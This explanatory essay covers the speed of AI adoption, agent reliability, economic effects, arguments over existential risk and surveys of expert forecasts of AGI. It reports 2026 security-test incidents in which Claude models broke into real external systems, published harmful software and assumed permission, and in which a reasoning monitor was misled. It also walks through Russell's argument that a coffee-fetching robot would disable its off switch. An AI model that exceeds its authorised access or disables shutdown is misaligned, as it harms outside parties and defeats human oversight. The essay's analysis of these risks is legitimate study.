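His software example is Linux, a free operating system modelled on Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux appeared in 1991, and within five years every graduate student in computer science had heard of it, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the servers behind online services and billions of mobile devices.

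Microsoft is an odd marker, though, because it sold the rival system and had strong reason to adopt Linux late. Google was running its search engine on Linux in the late 1990s, and Android brought Linux to ordinary phone buyers in 2008. By those markers, Linux took between seven and seventeen years. The 50-year figure also looks too high for container shipping, one of Brooks's own examples. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and containers had remade ports and world trade by the 1980s.

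Brooks's distinction is useful even if his periods are too long. New models every few weeks show how quickly research and product releases move, but it would be a mistake to expect hospitals or tax offices to change at the same pace.

### Capability and reliability

Even an agent that gets 95% of its tasks right can make mistakes on most days. If it does 20 tasks a day and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 36% chance of a day without mistakes. Its employer can expect about one mistake a day without knowing where it is. At 99% accuracy per task, 82% of days are free of mistakes. At 99.9%, 98% are, which still leaves about five days with a mistake in a working year of 250 days.

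A person who checks all of an AI's work can catch its mistakes, but checking uses up some of the time saved. Programmers can review code before it runs, which helps explain why they adopted coding assistants so quickly. By contrast, when an AI customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, no one reviews its decisions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They borrowed four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with small changes in its conditions (robustness), know when it is likely to be wrong (predictability) and do limited damage when it fails (safety). They turned these into twelve metrics, one of which is the consistency of outcomes:

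consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. An agent that succeeds on 80% of all attempts therefore scores 1 if it always completes the same tasks and always fails the rest, but 0.36 if it succeeds on 80% of its attempts at each task.

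The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made software tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

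Accuracy rose sharply over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, and Narayanan puts the gain at five or ten percentage points. Most agents recovered well when a tool crashed, but many did worse when a customer's request was reworded, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their confidence also matched their average success more closely, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, which a manager needs to decide what to check.

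These results depend partly on how the team defined reliability. They designed the metrics so that a more accurate agent would not automatically score higher, but a business mostly wants fewer mistakes, which greater accuracy provides. Very high accuracy also guarantees high consistency. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts must score at least 0.96 for consistency, however its failures are spread.

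In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that high enough accuracy might solve the problem. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They note that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they do not expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They more or less admit that this last claim is a guess. The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence about why firms were cautious in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2030.

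### A billion users and a quarter of firms

By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, by its own count. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. A quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reports that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw some effect on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing.

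The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because they count different things. The Census figure is a share of businesses, most of which are small, and a corner shop counts as much as a bank. Gallup counts people, including some who use a chatbot their employer didn't buy. Neither figure measures whether AI made the work better or faster.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock-market boom that came with it. Much of the money went on imports, which do not count towards GDP. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". On these numbers, by November 2026 the United States had gained more from building AI than from using it.

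Arithmetic in Narayanan's slides shows how generative AI could have many users but little effect on productivity, because most of them did not use it for much. Surveys in the early years of the boom found that 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

The same arithmetic shows why the speed of adoption matters. If people eventually used AI in half of all working hours, with the same saving, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Over 20 years, that would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which economists could easily attribute to other causes. Over five years, it would add about 2.4 points, more than doubling a rich country's normal growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative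 AI to raise the level of productivity, partly because, like the microscope, it helps people invent other things. But they say its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level, and past technologies took a long time.

Saving time on one task may also do little to speed up the whole job. In software, where AI adoption is furthest along, Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish only one and a half times as many projects. The estimate assumes that AI does not speed up the other two thirds, and he thinks those parts are growing, because making code easier to produce means there is more of it to specify, test and maintain.

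Radiology is a common example because of a famous wrong forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. But a hospital that reads more scans with more radiologists is also producing more, so the example is evidence against AI causing mass unemployment, not against it causing economic growth.

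The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may have caused it.

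### Growth and profit as tests of AGI

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would judge AI by economic growth alone, and in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in February 2025 he set the benchmark at world growth of 10%. In a passage quoted by Futurism, he described companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He also said that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should first produce "that Industrial Revolution type of growth".

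Nobody can pass this test by training a model on the questions, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But 10% annual growth is very high. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about seven years, while one growing at 2% takes 35. Economic historians generally put Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution at no more than about 2% a year, so it would have failed the test too.

Even AGI might change the economy slowly. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and proven forecasters to imagine rapid progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. It can do the work of any freelance programmer or paralegal, write prize-winning books, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. Under these conditions, the experts typically forecast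 annual American economic growth of around 4%, and the economists forecast 3.5%. Without assuming rapid progress, all the groups expected about 2.5%.

So these experts expect that machines could meet almost anyone's definition of AGI and still leave growth at less than half of Nadella's threshold. They could be wrong, because no economy has ever had such machines. Other economists cited in the study give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The study's experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. An observer who saw 3% growth in 2032 could not tell from that number whether AGI existed.

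Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, asked whether the companies building AI data centres will get their money back. On the podcast *Decoder* in late 2025, he estimated that equipping a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $80 billion. He put the industry's announced plans at about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion, and said the owners would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, which implies a rate of 10%. The chips also need replacing after about five years, which would cost another $800 billion a year if they account for half of the total.

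Krishna saw no way for the industry to earn a return on that scale, and he gave today's technology at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI, but he also expected it to bring businesses trillions of dollars in productivity. His calculation assumes that companies will build everything they have announced at 2025 prices, and they will surely scale back some of those plans.

If the American economy, at about $30 trillion, grew by Nadella's 10% instead of 2%, it would produce an extra $2.4 trillion in the first year. AI companies would need to keep a third of that to cover the interest in Krishna's estimate. At the growth rates that the economists expect, the companies would take much longer to earn that much, and their lenders might not be willing to wait. A crash would not prove that AI was useless. Many investors in Britain's railways lost their money in the 1840s, but the railways still transformed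 the country.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. Critics of the slow view say this breaks the historical pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Someone who asks one question a month also counts as a user, so measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did.

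They add in their later guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They also dismiss the well-known chart of ChatGPT's user growth in its first two months, because those users were curious early adopters and the service took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

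Later events have weakened both examples. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the slowdown did not last. The guide itself reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically, instead of making users pick one from a menu. Their slow uptake was therefore due partly to poor product design, which OpenAI fixed in a single release, and not only to users' habits.

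A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, and suggested that AI might need ten years where earlier technologies had needed 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone makes. Economic history partly supports the reader's view, though. A comparison published by the IMF (2025) finds that computing and communications raised productivity faster, and by more, than steam did in its early decades, and concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. If that trend continues, 40 years is too long an estimate for AI, though ten may still be too short.

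### Could AI do the work of adoption?

The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did seems to be that AI can help companies adopt it. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old database, read the manuals, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Entrepreneurs can also build new firms around AI from the start and take customers from competitors that are slow to change.

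In 2025 people were still doing much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, and even to individual farmers. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so they can probably do more of the technical work. Better software does not remove other obstacles. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and its staff may not want to explain their jobs to a machine that could replace them. Privacy law restricts which records a developer can see. A new drug needs clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years, and using AI to design the drug does not shorten the time a trial must spend following patients.

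Adoption is therefore likely to be very uneven. A marketing agency or a software start-up could reorganise within a year or two, while a court or a hospital might need twenty. Forecasts for the whole economy don't show this difference, or the large share of a rich country's spending that goes to slow sectors such as healthcare, education and government.

### What slow adoption implies about AGI

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. People sometimes cite it as a reason to think that AGI is distant, but it does not argue this. In their guide to it, the authors explain that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's mind about the thesis. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy if the world spent the next couple of decades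 adapting to them.

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's test nor forecasters' definition of high-level machine intelligence requires wide use, so AI could meet either one while most companies still reported no effect on profits.

Slow adoption can also slow the development of AI's abilities when a system has to learn on the job. Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her debate with Narayanan. The system can't learn from real failures until they happen, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Self-driving cars improved slowly in this way, while programming agents have improved faster because they can fail a million times on a test computer without hurting anyone. A hospital that keeps AI away from difficult patients also keeps it from learning how to treat them. If AGI is defined as the ability to do every desk job, medicine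 and social work could therefore delay it long after machines have mastered most of the others.

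## Why do some researchers and executives dismiss the killer-robot scenario?

An AI system could take decades to reach hospitals and tax offices and still be dangerous once it got there. In September 2026, many people suddenly began to argue about how dangerous AI could be. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

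Several of the industry's best-known figures dismissed these warnings within weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Yann LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

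In the killer-robot scenario, machines turn on humanity of their own accord. Researchers, executives and others who dismiss it tend to give several reasons at once: such machines are too far off to plan for, they would have no drive to dominate, people would notice trouble and correct it, and talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. These reasons are separate, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

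### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the best-known version of the "too far off" argument in early 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding may eventually kill some of them, but nobody can do anything useful about it today.

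Ng's evidence came from machine translation. The systems of 2015 had processed nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He thought an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he repeated the comparison with Mars in a 2017 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

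Machine translation improved enormously soon afterwards, and Ng's estimate seems to have shortened. He now describes AGI as decades away or longer, which is a much weaker reason not to prepare. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered the argument that human-level AI is too far off to prepare for. It put human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but said that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does.

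Suppose the safety work takes 20 years and the median forecast puts AGI 40 years away. Anyone who waits 20 years to start has a 50% chance of finishing too late, because AGI is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it. Ng's comparison also assumes that today's work would be useless. That was a fair worry in 2015, when nobody knew what kind of system to study, but it is harder to defend now that researchers can run experiments on agents that companies already sell.

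### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a poll to argue that experts were not worried. In March 2016 AAAI, the AI researchers' association, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. They were asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

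| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the poll had never asked about a threat. They wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning the world should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that the same answers could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

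Dafoe and Russell are right that the poll is evidence about dates. It comes from a small group of eminent people, and the option most of them chose covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about consequences in his own survey, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be, on balance, bad for humanity or worse. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed that risk should be judged from data, and apologised for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

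### No drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of killer robots confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans compete for status because natural selection shaped them to do so. In his view, people who imagine robots overthrowing their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines with no such evolutionary history. He finds it telling that few of them imagine an AI that can solve any problem but has no wish to rule anyone.

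LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not in itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are among the cleverest animals and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are no cleverer, fight over mates. LeCun and Zador argued that because AI systems did not evolve, they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

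Some stories about scheming machines exaggerate what the machine did on its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely claimed to be blind to get help. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls his account wildly misleading, because transcripts show that researchers had helped the model.

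In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" about AI were "pretty irresponsible". Elon Musk, who had recently told American governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation, replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). By July 2025 Zuckerberg was promising superintelligence in an open letter that acknowledged it would raise new safety concerns.

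The quarrel produced little argument, but Musk did give one useful example. He imagined an investment fund telling an AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer companies and start a war. It would do this because war was profitable, not because it hated anyone or wanted to rule.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that an AI with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because certain intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system can achieve more if it keeps running, nobody changes its goal, and it has more money and computing power. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them, not feelings.

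Russell's usual example is a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability p that someone will switch it off on the way, but the robot can disable its off switch first, at a small cost c in lost time. Its expected scores are then

leave the switch alone: 1 − p

disable the switch: 1 − c

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever p is larger than c. If p is 5% and c is 1%, its expected value is 0.95 with a working switch and 0.99 without one. The calculation has no term for fear, pride or a wish to live. Disabling the switch helps only because the robot can't fetch coffee when it is off.

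This counter-argument accepts, and even depends on, Pinker's claim about intelligence and goals, since a very capable machine whose goals came automatically from its intelligence might turn out to be wise. The argument doesn't require hostility, nor does it require consciousness or sentience, which Ng had said nobody was close to building. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the reasoning compelling but mostly philosophical, and set out to give it a mathematical basis.

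### An agent that nobody need build

LeCun rejected the coffee argument in a long public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019. He accepted that a machine with a badly chosen goal and no safeguards could be dangerous, as a car without brakes would be, but asked why anyone clever enough to build the machine would leave out the safeguards. The designer can add a penalty for disabling the switch. If the penalty lowers the robot's score by a further 0.10, the expected score for disabling the switch is only 0.89, so the robot leaves it alone.

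Russell worries that designers must think of every case in advance. Suppose the robot can lock its owner out of the kitchen for a penalty of 0.02. It then expects a reward of 0.98, and the penalty for touching the switch doesn't apply. The designer can add a penalty for locking doors, but a robot much cleverer than its designer will find routes the designer never considered.

Sceptics argue more convincingly that the coffee robot is an odd machine, because it weighs every action open to it and always takes the one with the highest score, whatever else that action does. Developers don't have to build such a machine. They can give a program one limited job, a time limit and no access to its own off switch, and have it stop afterwards. LeCun also observed in 2019 that practically no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without pursuing any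 objective, so a proof about ideal maximisers has little bearing on such a program.

The reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Nobody needs to build persistent, goal-seeking agents, but companies want them because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful. Agents that work for many hours and find their own way around problems are now ordinary products. They are still not ideal maximisers, and much of their behaviour comes from imitating people. LeCun's preferred alternative to language models is closer to the coffee robot than a chatbot is, since it searches for the actions whose predicted result is nearest to a goal. He would put the safeguards into that goal, so safety depends largely on whether designers can specify them well enough.

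### The security tests of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. The models were told that there was no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had left one open. OpenAI's agents had also hacked a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

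LeCun blames the people who ran the tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, calling the supposedly sealed environments "leaky and horribly designed". Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all of its incidents, and in July it described them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour.

In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from different points in the record and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.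 Another model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that it had permission and attacked anyway. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Anthropic calls these faults recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Some of the models tried to stop the task. Pinker and LeCun would have predicted this. The models showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they tried to avoid being shut down.

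Omohundro's argument also fits the incidents. The harm was a side effect of a narrow and fairly innocent goal, and Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts because it needed them for the exercise. LeCun's remark is therefore only half right. A locksmith who is hired to open a practice door and breaks into the house next door has not done exactly what the customer asked. The conditions were also unusual, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate, which matters because Anthropic has mostly been judging its own models so far.

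### Would people notice in time?

Pinker finds it bizarre to suppose that engineers would forget about safety. He argues that they made table saws and space heaters reasonably safe without a new moral philosophy, and he expected AI to develop slowly, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". LeCun argued similarly in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI advances gradually, one field after another, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. He also said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

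In their 2019 exchange, Russell and LeCun both used Facebook as evidence. The company had once tuned its service to maximise clicks, which rewarded misleading headlines, and later changed the objective. Russell took this as proof that sensible people do give powerful systems the wrong goal, while LeCun, who worked there, saw proof that they notice and fix the mistake. Both were right, but Facebook's software could not resist the change, and the company had years to make it.

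Anthropic's incidents provide a more direct test, with mixed results. One of the four happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

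Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and a later search through 481 million records found no other case as serious. In a simulated copy of one faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the copy was in fact a simulation, and the newer models' output identified it as one before they acted.

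Engineers made jet aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, so LeCun's comparison supports learning from failure as long as each failure is small enough to survive, as the 2026 incidents were. Pinker's confidence also depended on his view that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and would leave plenty of time, which has become harder to defend.

### Harm that AI already does

Many critics care less about whether the scenario is possible than about the problems it draws attention away from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among those neglected problems. In 2015 and 2017, Ng thought job losses were a more serious worry than evil AI, though he now expects AI to create far more jobs than it destroys. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans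 by 2030* (Marcus, 2026) that constant talk of extinction had made AI's real harms worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doesn't mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it becomes "very, very harmful" when it is the dominant subject.

Ng and Huang also question the motives behind the warnings. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng said there were many incentives to create fear, though he allowed that some people who spread it were sincere. He argued that large companies want rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Huang suspects that AI companies want relief from laws that already apply to them. His own motives can be questioned too, because his company would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Constantin writes that The Next Web looked into the wave of warnings that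 followed Coxon's resignation and found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating.

A warning can be true even if the people giving it have bad motives, and the complaint about distraction is about what deserves attention, not how likely a catastrophe is. Governments can also attend to more than one danger. Constantin notes that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents along with loss of human control. But politicians and journalists have limited time, and a headline about extinction will usually get more attention than one about a biased hiring program.

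### What forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's answer depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, those chances rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This partly supports Pinker, whose argument works best if progress is slow.

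| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang (2026) | The world ends | By 2030 | 0% |
| Ng (2023) | AI causes human extinction | A century | About 1 in 10 million |
| Median expert, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI causes human extinction | A decade | Over 10% |

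The rows are not directly comparable, because killing a tenth of humanity is a far lower threshold than extinction. Even so, Ng's figure is very low. If only one in a thousand of the panel's catastrophes ended in extinction, the slow scenario would still imply a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction by 2100, which is 200 times his estimate.

Nobody has a record of predicting events like these, and the wording of a question can affect the answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, complained that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. The institute reduced this problem somewhat by also asking about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15%.

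The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public, whom Ng thinks the media have frightened, gave only 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, none of which requires a machine that turns against its makers.

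### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. It can do this with narrow AI, or with hardly any. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the late twentieth century, works without general intelligence. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source.

People who reject the killer-robot scenario often still worry about robotic weapons. LeCun and Zador wrote that AI would almost certainly be used in weapons, and that in the worst case armies of robots under human command might fight a third world war. Pinker was less worried, because he thought an evil genius trying to release a battalion of killer robots would have to recruit perfectly loyal accomplices and avoid detection, blunders and bad luck. But a government can develop the same robots legally, with a budget and thousands of staff, and several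 are trying to.

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Russia and the United States have resisted a legally binding treaty. The weapons would raise the same questions even if Ng had been right that evil AI was centuries away.

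## What do surveys of experts say about the date?

AI researchers have usually expected human-level machines much sooner than the centuries Andrew Ng thought in 2015 that evil AI might take. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, whose median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than later surveys have used.

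People who think AGI is distant and people who think it is close both say that experts agree with them, but some of the polls they cite give no useful date. Etzioni's poll put all answers of more than 25 years into one category, and the AAAI survey asked whether scaling would lead to AGI, not when AGI would come.

The best-known series that does give dates began in 2016, when Katja Grace and others surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They repeated nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023. The table gives the combined forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

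| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In the six years to 2022, the date by which surveyed experts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but that does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave almost exactly the same date as everyone else.

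### The survey of October 2023

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part.

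A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but it would be a problem if the people who replied were mostly those with strong views about AGI. The invitations therefore said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Afterwards the team looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, but citation count made no significant difference to the date people gave for HLMI.

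Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so the survey might have produced a somewhat earlier date if everyone had replied.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts clearly did not dominate the survey, which makes bias less of a concern, but the quality of the answers is more doubtful because most respondents were giving quick estimates on a subject they had not studied closely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

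### How the answers became one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years and fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047.

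This is different from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 85% and 98%. The average is 40%, but the middle answer is 10%, and none of the five gave an answer close to 40%.

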